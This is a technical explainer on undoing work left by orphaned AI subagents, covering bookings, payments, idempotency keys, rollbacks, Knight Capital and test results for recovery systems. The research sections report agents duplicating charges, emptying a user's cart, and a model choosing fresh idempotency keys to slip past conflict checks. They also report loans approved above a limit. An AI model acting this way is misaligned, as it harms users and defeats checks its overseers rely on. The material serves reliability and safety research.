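|---|---|---|---|
| On hold, unpaid | Cancel, or let it lapse | Free until the payment deadline | The airline releases the seat |
| Paid, inside the void window | Ask for a quote and confirm it | Full refund, typically for 24 hours | The ticket stands and the window closes |
| Paid, after the void window | Ask for a quote and confirm it | Set by the fare; the refund may be credit | The ticket stands until departure |
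| Departed without the passenger | Usually nothing | Often the whole fare | The money is gone |

### Hotel rooms and hire cars

Hotels more often put the full fee schedule in the booking. Booking.com's *Cancellation policies*, written for companies that sell its rooms, describes three kinds of rate. With a flexible rate, the guest can cancel for free until a deadline the hotel sets, such as two days before arrival or noon on the day of arrival. A partially refundable rate always carries a cancellation fee, which may be the first night or half the price. With a non-refundable rate, the guest owes the full cancellation fee as soon as they book, unless local law requires otherwise. The hotel in the conference trip has a partially refundable rate.

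An agent that compares hotels may not see these fees in time. For partially refundable rates, the search results show only that a fee exists, and the amount appears in a preview just before the booking. An agent that skips the preview can't record the compensation's cost in the log. The deadlines are in Coordinated Universal Time, so a free-cancellation period that ends at 23:00 in the booking data ends at midnight in Paris in winter. A manager that confuses the two time zones can miss the deadline by an hour or cancel earlier than it needs to.

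Fees can change after booking, so Booking.com advises retrieving the terms again immediately before cancelling. The companion guide *Cancel reservations and insurance policies* also recommends checking afterwards that the cancellation went through. A recovery manager needs both checks because the log holds the terms from when the subagent booked.

An abandoned car hire booking can become more expensive to undo over time. Under Booking.com's default terms, a customer who cancels more than 48 hours before collection gets a full refund. A customer who cancels within 48 hours of collection loses the price of three rental days, and one who cancels after the collection time or never turns up gets no refund. For a five-day rental at €50 a day, the cost of undoing the booking rises from zero to €150 and then to €250 if nobody acts. Hotels also charge no-show fees, which are usually at least as high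 as the late-cancellation fee.

The insurance for such a car has no cancellation terms of its own, and Booking.com cancels it automatically with the car. If the manager cancels the car first, its later request to cancel the insurance may fail because the insurance is already cancelled.

### Authorisation, capture and refund

A card payment usually has two stages. The buyer's bank first sets the money aside (authorisation), and the seller then collects it (capture). Many shops do both at once, but a hotel may authorise the full price before arrival and capture it when the guest leaves. If the seller voids (cancels) the authorisation before capture, the bank releases the money. After capture, the seller has to send a refund.

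Only the seller can void or refund a payment. A recovery manager acting for the traveller can ask the conference to do this for the €300 fee, and the conference then instructs its payment company.

Refunding a payment also costs the seller more than cancelling it. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* states that cancelling a payment before completion is free, but Stripe keeps its processing fee if the seller refunds the payment later. Currency conversion fees aren't returned either, according to Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments*. The traveller may receive the full €300 and regard the payment as undone, but the conference has lost a few euros because of an orphaned subagent it had no part in, a cost that a seller may reasonably pass on.

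| State of the payment | How to undo it | Cost | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created, not authorised | The seller cancels it | None | The buyer pays nothing |
| Authorised | The seller cancels it | None | The authorisation lapses |
| Captured | The seller refunds it | The seller's processing fee | The seller keeps the money |
| Disputed by the buyer | The card issuer decides, after hearing the seller | Varies | The seller usually loses |

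A seller can capture less than the authorised amount. If the hotel had authorised the €600 but not yet captured it, it could capture only its €60 cancellation fee, and Stripe would automatically release the other €540. Most payments allow only one capture, so it has to include everything the guest owes.

An authorisation works like a hold on a flight, with a deadline that depends on the card and the way of paying. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives these periods:

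| Way of paying | How long the authorisation lasts |
|---|---|
| Visa, online, started by the customer | 7 days |
| Visa, online, started by the seller | 4 days and 18 hours |
| Mastercard, American Express or Discover, online | 7 days |
| Mastercard, American Express or Discover, in person | 2 days |
| PayPal | 10 days, which Stripe tries to extend to 20 |
| Klarna | Until midnight on the 28th day |

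Visa might treat an agent's payment as initiated by either the cardholder or the merchant, because Stripe and the card networks classify payments by signs that the cardholder took part. Using the expiry time that Stripe reports for each charge is therefore safer than calculating one.

When an authorisation expires, Stripe marks the payment as cancelled and the buyer gets the money back without asking. This default helps when a subagent is orphaned, but the seller can change it. Stripe is testing an option that captures the money automatically about six hours before expiry, so the buyer would pay even if the subagent had abandoned the payment. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, describes another exception in its *Authorize and Capture Guide*. Depending on a further setting, the shop's system may capture purchases made through AI agents immediately, even if the shop has chosen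 to capture later. A designer who relies on several days of free cancellation should check that the seller's system allows it.

### Settling a payment whose outcome is unknown

Cancelling a Stripe payment prevents any further charge on it, which is one of the safeguards the conference payment needed. Stripe refuses to cancel a payment that has already succeeded. A seller who doesn't know whether a payment went through can therefore try to cancel it first, and refund it only if Stripe reports that it succeeded. Either way, the seller learns what happened and no later charge can occur. While Stripe is still processing a payment, it allows cancellation only for US bank accounts, so with other methods the seller may have to wait and try again.

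This requires the payment's Stripe reference. If the reference never arrived, the sender has to rely on the idempotency key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* states that the first version of its API keeps a key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it, after which Stripe treats a repeated request as a new one. If the conference passes the agent's key on to Stripe, repeating the request of 13:58 is safe until 13:58 the next day. If the traveller takes two days to answer the manager's question, the manager could trigger a second €300 charge by repeating the request, even with the right key.

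Stripe therefore advises against retrying after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. The sender should instead look up the payment, check the notifications Stripe sent, and ask support if neither settles it. Version 2 of Stripe's API keeps keys for 30 days. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours, after which a customer can reuse a key for a different request. The log entry for a payment should record when its key expires, next to the deadline for undoing the payment.

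Even within the 24 hours, repeating a request may not reveal whether the payment went through. The first version of Stripe's API stores error responses along with successful ones. If the first attempt ended in an internal server error, every repeat with the same key returns that error, even if Stripe charged the card and later repaired its records. Stripe tells developers to treat such an error as an unknown outcome. It also recommends that they attach their own identifier to each payment so they can match a notification to the right job. For the conference payment, that identifier could be trip-88-T3.

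Stripe returns an error if a request reuses an idempotency key with different details. This check suits language models well, because a successor that reads "pay the conference fee" might pick a more expensive ticket. If it did so under the old key, it would get an error instead of a second charge.

### When a refund takes weeks or fails

A refund usually reaches the buyer's account 5 to 10 business days (one to two weeks) after the seller requests it. In the closing report for trip-88, the operator was to check the card account after a week. If the €300 hasn't arrived by then, the bank may just be slow.

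If the seller issues a refund soon after the charge, it may go through as a reversal, so the original charge disappears from the statement and no separate credit appears. An operator who searches for a €300 credit would find none and might ask for the money again. The operator should instead check that the account shows no net payment to the conference.

Refunds can fail after Stripe has sent them, for example if the buyer has closed the account. The bank then returns the money to Stripe, which can take up to 30 days, and the seller has to refund the buyer another way. If the seller's Stripe balance is too low, card refunds can be delayed, while refunds to most other payment methods fail at once. The recovery manager isn't involved in any of this and may have finished weeks earlier, so the person named in the closing report has to follow up.

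The traveller can also dispute the charge with the bank, which starts a separate process for returning the money. If the traveller sees an unexpected €300 on the statement and disputes it while the manager's refund is pending, a card refund may fail, and Stripe recommends resolving the matter through the dispute. With direct debits from a bank account, both the refund and the dispute may succeed, and the traveller would receive €600. The rule that only one party owns the recovery has to include the traveller, who should hear about a pending refund before the statement arrives.

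### Agents' purchases and who pays for a mistake

Companies have begun to standardise how agents pay. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In its first version, an agent could cancel a checkout until the purchase was complete. After that, the seller handled any refund under its own terms and reported it back. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, had users sign a statement of what an agent may buy. The statement could include an expiry time and a requirement that the purchase be refundable. That requirement would have kept the conference trip free of pivots. Neither protocol's first version made a final sale reversible, so compensation still depended on the seller.

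If the agent books the wrong week, the buyer has weak or uncertain legal protection, which Bramwell (2026) calls "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. US consumer rules mainly concern payments that the customer did not authorise. Under Regulation Z, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, meaning use by someone with no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder gained nothing. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a payment does not count as unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's authority had ended.

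A traveller who gave an agent a card has probably authorised whatever the agent buys, even by mistake. Both definitions refer to a person, so it is unclear how they apply to software. Under Regulation E, a payment by an orphaned subagent might still count as authorised after someone stops the orchestrator, so that person should also tell the bank or withdraw the card.

European law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases, but this wouldn't help much with a trip. The Consumer Rights Directive exempts hotel rooms and hire cars booked for particular dates, and most of it doesn't apply to passenger transport. The refund therefore depends on the seller's cancellation terms, and the traveller bears any unrefunded amount unless the company running the agents has agreed to cover it.

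### Returning to an earlier version of a program

A deployment puts a new version of a program on the computers that run it. Unlike cancelling a flight booking, undoing a deployment usually needs no other company's agreement, because the organisation controls both the program and the computers. If the old version is still available, undoing the deployment can be as simple as installing it again. The best time to do this is early, so careful teams start with one server or a small share of users. An error then affects little, and most of the system never needs to be restored.

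An abandoned deployment doesn't expire on its own, so if a subagent has updated three of eight servers when its orchestrator dies, the system runs two versions until someone intervenes. People may not notice, because both versions answer requests. Whether this causes problems depends on whether they can use the same data and accept the same input.

Changes to the servers, databases and other infrastructure a program runs on can also stop partway. AWS's CloudFormation creates and changes these resources as a group, called a stack, from a written description. AWS does this work itself, so it continues if the agent that requested it crashes. If an update fails, CloudFormation tries to return the whole stack to its previous state, much like backward recovery in a saga.

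That rollback can fail too. In an example from AWS's *Continue rolling back an update*, someone has deleted the old database outside CloudFormation. CloudFormation's records still list it, so the tool tries to return to a database that no longer exists. The stack then can't be updated until someone restores it to a working state. The operator can fix the cause and continue the rollback, or tell CloudFormation to skip the resources that block it. AWS advises skipping as few as possible, because one failed resource may have caused others that depend on it to fail. Skipped resources stay as they are, so the description may no longer match the real system.

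AWS attributes such failures to changes made outside the tool, often by newcomers or members of other teams. An AI subagent with access to a command line could easily do the same. If it repairs a server by hand and its orchestrator then dies, the next rollback starts from a record that no longer matches the server. The agent should make every change through the tool, for the same reason that every booking should go through the saga log.

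Some AWS customers can pass a failed rollback to AWS engineers. AWS's *Stack from CloudFormation Template* gives an expected duration of 240 minutes for that request. An organisation that relies on rollback in an emergency should know how it would manage during those four hours.

### Database changes that old code can't read

The old version of a program may no longer work once a new version has changed the data. Suppose a conference stores each visitor's name in one column of a database. A new version of its program splits the name into separate columns for first name and family name, then deletes the old column. If the new version turns out to have a fault, the old one can't run in its place because it needs the deleted column. Restoring a backup of the database would bring the column back, but it would also erase all registrations made after the backup.

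Programmers avoid this with a method called expand-then-contract (or expand and contract). They first add the new structure next to the old one, then move the program over in several releases, and delete the old structure only when nothing uses it:

| Release | Columns it writes | Columns it reads | Earlier releases that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | – |
| 2 | Old and new | Old | 1 |
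| 3 | Old and new | New | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | New | New | 3 |

The team adds the new columns before release 2, copies the existing names into them between releases 2 and 3, and deletes the old column once release 4 has run without trouble for a while.

The last column of the table gives the compensation available at each point. While release 3 is running, both sets of columns are complete, so the team can return to either earlier release without losing a registration. Once release 4 stops filling the old column, release 2 would still start, but the names of the latest visitors would be missing. Deleting the old column is the pivot of this saga. After that, the team can't return to release 3 either, because that release still writes to the deleted column.

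If the team returns from release 2 to release 1, the old program fills only the old column, so the new columns become out of date. A log should record that the team has to repeat the copying before it tries release 3.

The method suits orphaned work because every stage leaves a working system. If the agent in charge disappears after release 2, the conference database is left with two unused columns and a few extra writes. A successor can continue next week or remove the columns. However, one change takes three new releases instead of one, and teams in a hurry may be tempted to combine them.

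### Knight Capital

Returning to an earlier software version can also do direct harm. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after an error in the system that sent its share orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code ran when an order carried a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

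Power Peg had become dangerous in the meantime. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many had already gone through. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

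In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. The SEC found that removing the code had "worsened the problem", but its order doesn't give a separate figure for the loss that step caused. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to SEC (2013).

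Knight's staff removed the new code but did not reverse the deployment's other change, the new use of the marker. Removing the code seemed a reasonable compensation because it returned the servers to a version that had run for years, but that version had been safe only as long as no order carried the marker. A recovery manager that rolls back a program needs to check what else changed with it, including the input that other systems send.

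Knight also tried to repair the system before stopping it. Disconnecting it from the market would have prevented further trades whatever the cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

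No earlier version of the code could undo the trades. Knight was left with shares it hadn't wanted, and other investors had bought and sold at prices that its orders had moved. Like a booking or a payment, a deployment is cheapest to undo before anyone outside has acted on it:

| Kind of action | Cheapest moment to undo it | Default if abandoned | Usual residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | While the seat or room is on hold | A hold lapses; a paid booking stands and may end as a no-show | A cancellation fee, or credit in place of money |
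| Payment | Before the seller captures the money | An authorisation usually lapses; a captured payment stands | The seller's processing fee and a wait of one to two weeks |
| Deployment | On the first server, while old code can still read the data | The installed versions keep running, even if they differ | Leftover data structures, and whatever the new version did while it ran |

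## What tests on AI agents show

Knight's staff had to work out a repair while the faulty system kept trading, and one of their attempts made things worse. A language model that recovers an orphaned subagent's work without a procedure is in a similar position. It reads the log, guesses what is left to do and starts sending requests. Ordinary software can instead follow fixed rules and doesn't need to understand the trip. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on failures much milder than the loss of an orchestrator.

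### When a model repairs its own work

The best evidence on model-led recovery comes from unstaged failures. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other applications that agents operate by writing short programs. A program may put an item in a cart, save an address and then fail before it places the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and reruns it, although the first two changes have already taken effect.

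The researchers drew 200 possible cases at random from 1,917 and replayed them. In 145, they confirmed from the databases that a change had gone through before the failure. They could judge what followed in 143 of these, and in 30 of those the agent's recovery did harm. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. In all 30 cases, the damage remained at the end of the run.

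Twenty of these recoveries duplicated an effect. Four destroyed something unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled before the run. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Idempotency keys can help only with the duplicates. They wouldn't stop a recovering agent from cancelling a hotel room the traveller had booked personally the week before.

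Keys can fail to prevent even duplicates when the model chooses them. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, supply its own keys. This didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model tended to give a repeated operation a new key. When the researchers set the keys for the completed calls themselves, the software reported three conflicts, and the model avoided each by picking another key. They cite a similar result from Rubicon, a study of crashes around tool calls, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

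Software could instead derive the key from the content of the request. In the recorded runs, this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after clearing it. A key that belongs to a step in the saga log avoids this confusion, as long as the successor resends the logged request instead of asking a model to write a new one.

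GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b account for 123 of the 143 cases, so the rate of about a quarter may not hold for current models. But a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, damaged correct work in almost half of its runs in the false-accusation study described earlier.

### Letting a model write the compensations

*SagaLLM* gives models the largest role. People first settle an itinerary with its dates, budget and dependencies. Language models then turn it into a workflow and create two agents for each booking, one to make it and one to compensate it. The models also decide what each agent has to log.

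Two more agents supervise the work. A validation agent checks each result before it counts as final, for example by confirming that the hotel booking covers every night and that the total is within the budget. If a check fails, a coordinating agent runs the compensations in reverse order of dependency and replans the affected part of the trip.

Chang and Geng, who developed SagaLLM, tested it in March 2025 on four scheduling problems, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 working alone. In one, a wedding guest called Pat reaches the airport at 12:40 to collect two friends. At 13:00, an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat leaving for the airport at 13:05, although Pat had already arrived there. Claude 3.7 acknowledged the accident but didn't lengthen the drive. A model that loses track of completed steps like this could easily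 book the conference flight twice. SagaLLM's stored record of past actions is a sensible protection against that.

However, these results are worked examples without success rates. The problems involve timetables, with no outside bookings to cancel and no agent crashes, so they don't test the claim in an earlier version of *SagaLLM* that compensation stays reliable when the original agents are unavailable.

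### Fixed code around the tool calls

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the planning to the model and move most of the recovery into ordinary code. Their system works in five steps:

1. *Log.* An interceptor records each tool call as pending before it runs, and as completed or failed afterwards.
2. *Retry.* If an error looks temporary, a recovery manager waits and repeats the call.
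3. *Substitute.* If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
4. *Undo.* If no substitute works, it rebuilds the order of the calls from the log and compensates all of them in reverse.
5. *Report.* It adds an account of the failure and the compensations to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

To reverse a booking, the manager needs to be told which tool to use and what arguments to give it. A developer can supply this in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description. Otherwise, a language model works it out. This happened in most of the tests, so although the manager's code was fixed, one of its most important inputs came from a model.

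The researchers compared four set-ups, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash: their own system, RAC; SagaLLM; a plain LangGraph agent; and the same agent with recovery instructions and examples in its prompt. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases. The plain agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of shop tasks and 45% of telephone-company tasks. These success rates include cases where the agent handed the customer to a person and left no effects behind. RAC completed 99% of the telephone-company tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and handed over most of the rest.

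The harder tests had failures that the task description didn't mention. In two of them, the agent had to schedule jobs on machines that broke down, either temporarily or for good. The third was a group booking. The agent booked flights for three people one at a time, the system always refused the third booking, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. The researchers ran each problem three times, and repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, a stronger model:

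| Successful runs out of three | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Group booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain agent, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompted agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted agent, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| SagaLLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SagaLLM, GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RAC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| RAC, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

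The group booking is the closest of these to a half-booked trip, and every system failed it with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations were the cause but say that firm conclusions need more results. Three runs each are also too few to rank the systems. With Gemini, RAC succeeded twice and the prompted agent never did, but if two successes were spread at random across their six runs, both would come from the same system 40% of the time. For one of the easier planning problems, one table in the paper lists three successes for RAC and another lists one.

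The comparison with SagaLLM has another weakness, because the results describe a version the researchers had repaired. The published code failed when they ran it, and its developers didn't reply to them. The researchers added a missing part, rewrote prompts and fixed errors in the code SagaLLM generated. Still, one failure looks typical of a planner that keeps starting again. When the researchers removed the limits on the permanent-breakdown problem, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could carry a fee with real hotels.

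When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no effects, which is risky. The researchers chose this default because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no opposite, and stopping at each of them would make the system unusable. But the email to the conference host has no opposite either. RAC would cancel the trip and report that nothing was left to undo, while the host still expected a visitor. For orphaned work, it is safer to assume that a tool without a compensation does have effects, and a developer can mark the harmless tools once.

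RAC always undoes everything, even if the traveller on the conference trip would want to keep the flight. In its published pseudocode, a failed compensation ends the rollback and sends the user an error, so if the hotel refused to cancel, the flight might stay booked past 18:00.

### Lost replies and early emails

Atomix, the runtime that holds back irreversible effects until a job commits, relies even less on the model. If a call fails, Atomix compensates for the effects that have already taken place and tries again.

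Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on the shop tasks in τ-bench with GPT-4.1. They made each tool call fail with a set probability, sometimes before it took effect and sometimes afterwards, when only the reply was lost. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, leftovers or failed compensations:

| Clean successes | No faults (10 runs) | 10% of calls fail (30 runs) | 30% of calls fail (30 runs) |
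|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the highest fault rate, four other methods scored between 3% and 7%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats its calls, did about as well as Atomix, with 16 successes against 17. There was also no significant difference between the two in a larger comparison, with 114 runs each at the 10% fault rate. They performed similarly with newer models too, GPT-5 on websites and Claude Sonnet 4 on desktop tasks. The low score for sagas applies to a simple version the researchers built for the comparison, not to a commercial workflow engine.

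Lost replies caused most of the difference in success rates. When the researchers injected only this fault, at the 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs, the plain saga in 43% and the unprotected agent in 30%. When they injected only duplicate deliveries, the unprotected agent did best, with 73%. The conference payment example involves a lost reply, so the results suggest that the extra protection is most useful against the kind of fault that orphaned work faces.

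Atomix differed from checkpoint replay in how it handled emails. In the trials mentioned earlier, Atomix held back all 500 unwanted emails, while checkpoint replay sent 200 and the plain saga sent 400. Checkpoint replay sometimes sends an email again when it repeats a call. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

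The researchers then ran a test that combined faults, agents competing for the same orders, and an irreversible final confirmation. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix finished cleanly in 65% of runs and checkpoint replay in 25%. Three other methods were within three points of Atomix, so several designs can handle this mixture.

Atomix runs as a single process, which limits how much it can help with orphaned subagents. Mohammadi and colleagues killed that process at four points around a call, 50 times each, and found no duplicate effects. If the crash came before the call, the effect never happened, and someone still had to request it. These were small tests of one component, and the researchers don't claim that Atomix recovers safely across several machines.

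### Killing the coordinator

Janus has the most thorough crash tests of the four systems. Its coordinator logs each decision before acting and works out a saga's state from that log alone, so after a crash it rereads the log, recovers the same state and continues.

Arslan wrote 14 scenarios, including a failed compensation, a refused approval and two sagas competing for one resource. In each, he killed the coordinator at every change of state and checked that the resumed saga ended the same way as an uninterrupted one. The outcomes matched after all 144 kills inside a single test process and all 81 through the daemon, the background service that normally runs Janus. In a separate 72-hour test, he killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times, and the log was never corrupted.

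All of these tests ran on one machine, with one program writing the log. In a drill, a backup copy took over in 185 milliseconds, but it lacked one of 40 entries that the original had confirmed. If the missing entry recorded the intent to pay the €300 conference fee, a successor could conclude that nobody had sent the request and pay again. Arslan didn't compare Janus with other systems under the same faults, and nobody else has deployed it.

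In tests separate from the kills, a real model, Gemma 4 31B, assessed 50 invented loan applications with a lending limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions included the limit, the model approved no loan above it, so Janus had nothing to block. When only Janus's rules included the limit, the model approved six loans above it, and Janus blocked all six payments. Arslan points out that an ordinary program with the same short rule would have blocked them too. In another run, he forced a failure in the step after each of five payments, and Janus refunded all five.

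As mentioned earlier, Janus could count a person's approval for 100 as approval for 1,000,000. It also kept the pending proposal only in memory, so if it restarted between the question and the answer, the approval applied to whatever the agent proposed next. For example, a traveller might agree to cancel the hotel, and a replacement agent could use that answer to cancel the flight.

Each log entry was valid by itself, so Janus's audit found nothing wrong. Arslan discovered the defect only while designing the loan experiment, after Janus had passed all its own checks. He changed Janus so that the log locks in the proposal and the coordinator rejects an approval for anything else. Later reviews found five ways around this fix, and he has since closed them. Recovery code has bugs like any other software, and a successor that takes over mid-conversation with the traveller is likely to run into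 them.

### What the failures have in common

In most of these tests, a tool call fails but the agent in charge survives, so it still has the plan and can choose what to do next. The same is true of other benchmarks. *OrchestraBench* (2026) disrupted a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent as it worked through a chain of calculations. When a tool failed, the agent did the sum by hand and always recovered. It recovered from unclear delegation in 30% of runs, and never from conflicting answers by subagents. In a version about loan approvals, its recovery from tool failures fell to 70%. An agent can't do the work of some tools itself, such as one that issues airline tickets. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a similar test, which compares recovery policies on identical faults.

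Killing a coordinator is a harder test, but the coordinator in these experiments comes back and reads its own history. An orphaned subagent's orchestrator doesn't come back, and the subagent may keep acting in the meantime:

| What fails | What remains | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call | The orchestrator, with its plan | RAC, most Atomix trials, *OrchestraBench* |
| A coordinating program, which restarts | Its log or history | Janus, Atomix's crash trials, Khan's tests of workflow engines |
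| The orchestrator, permanently | A running subagent, its requests and the log | In none of these studies |

One of Janus's scenarios comes close to testing a permanently lost orchestrator. In it, a saga starts a smaller saga that can commit independently, and then the larger one fails. But the same coordinator manages both sagas and still has their records, and no language model carries on with outdated instructions. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving a fresh agent the record of a failed agent's partial effects. But its orchestrator survives and hands over the record, and the paper lists recovery from such unpredictable work as an open question. A test of a permanently lost orchestrator may exist elsewhere, and one would be easy to build from the parts already described.

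### A test for an orphaned subagent

The conference trip can serve as the task. The airline, the hotel, the payment provider and the mail server would be simulations, each with a private ledger that no agent can change. The orchestrator and the subagent would run on separate machines, and a third would store the saga log.

Each of the trip's four steps can be in any of the four crash states described earlier, which gives 16 possible crash points. At one of them, the tester kills the orchestrator, deletes its context and prevents any restart.

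After the orchestrator dies, the subagent keeps its context, credentials and instructions to book a trip. The test doesn't cancel requests already sent, and the payment provider processes some of them several minutes late. The subagent is told of the orchestrator's death in a third of the runs, isn't told in another third, and dies too in the rest.

Existing tests directly compare model-led and coded recovery only for failed calls. To extend that comparison to orphaned work, a test should give the same failures to at least three successors: a language model with the log and the tools, a coded recovery manager, and a coded manager that uses a model only to decide whether to undo or finish the work.

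In half the runs, the traveller still wants the trip, and in the other half the colleague has dropped out. Without this variation, a successor could score perfectly by always cancelling or always finishing. A simulated traveller answers questions, sometimes after 18:00.

The tester should take the results from the providers' ledgers and not from the agents' reports, and keep watching for a simulated day to catch late charges:

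| What to count | Example on the trip |
|---|---|
| Duplicate effects | Two charges for one conference place |
| Late effects | The orphan books a new hotel after the manager has cancelled the old one |
| Missing effects | The log shows the fee as paid, but the conference has no registration |
| Groundless compensations | A refund for a charge that never happened |
| Damage to other work | The successor cancels the traveller's own dinner reservation |
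| Unauthorised actions | A new payment under a grant that covers only cancellations |
| Avoidable cost | €180 in fees where €60 would have been enough |
| Errors in the closing report | "Clean" beside a flight that is still booked |

The tester should also record how long each takeover lasts and how often the successor calls a person, because a manager that escalates every case would do no damage but would recover none of the unfinished work.

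The number of runs matters as much as the design. If none of n runs fails, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no run fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% after three runs, 14% after 20 and 1% after 300, at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% at every kill point would take about 300 faultless runs at each, or 4,800 per successor. Twenty runs at each point would be enough to find the common failures. The tester could then concentrate on the case where a payment request gets no reply, since the systems in the Atomix trials differed most when replies were lost.
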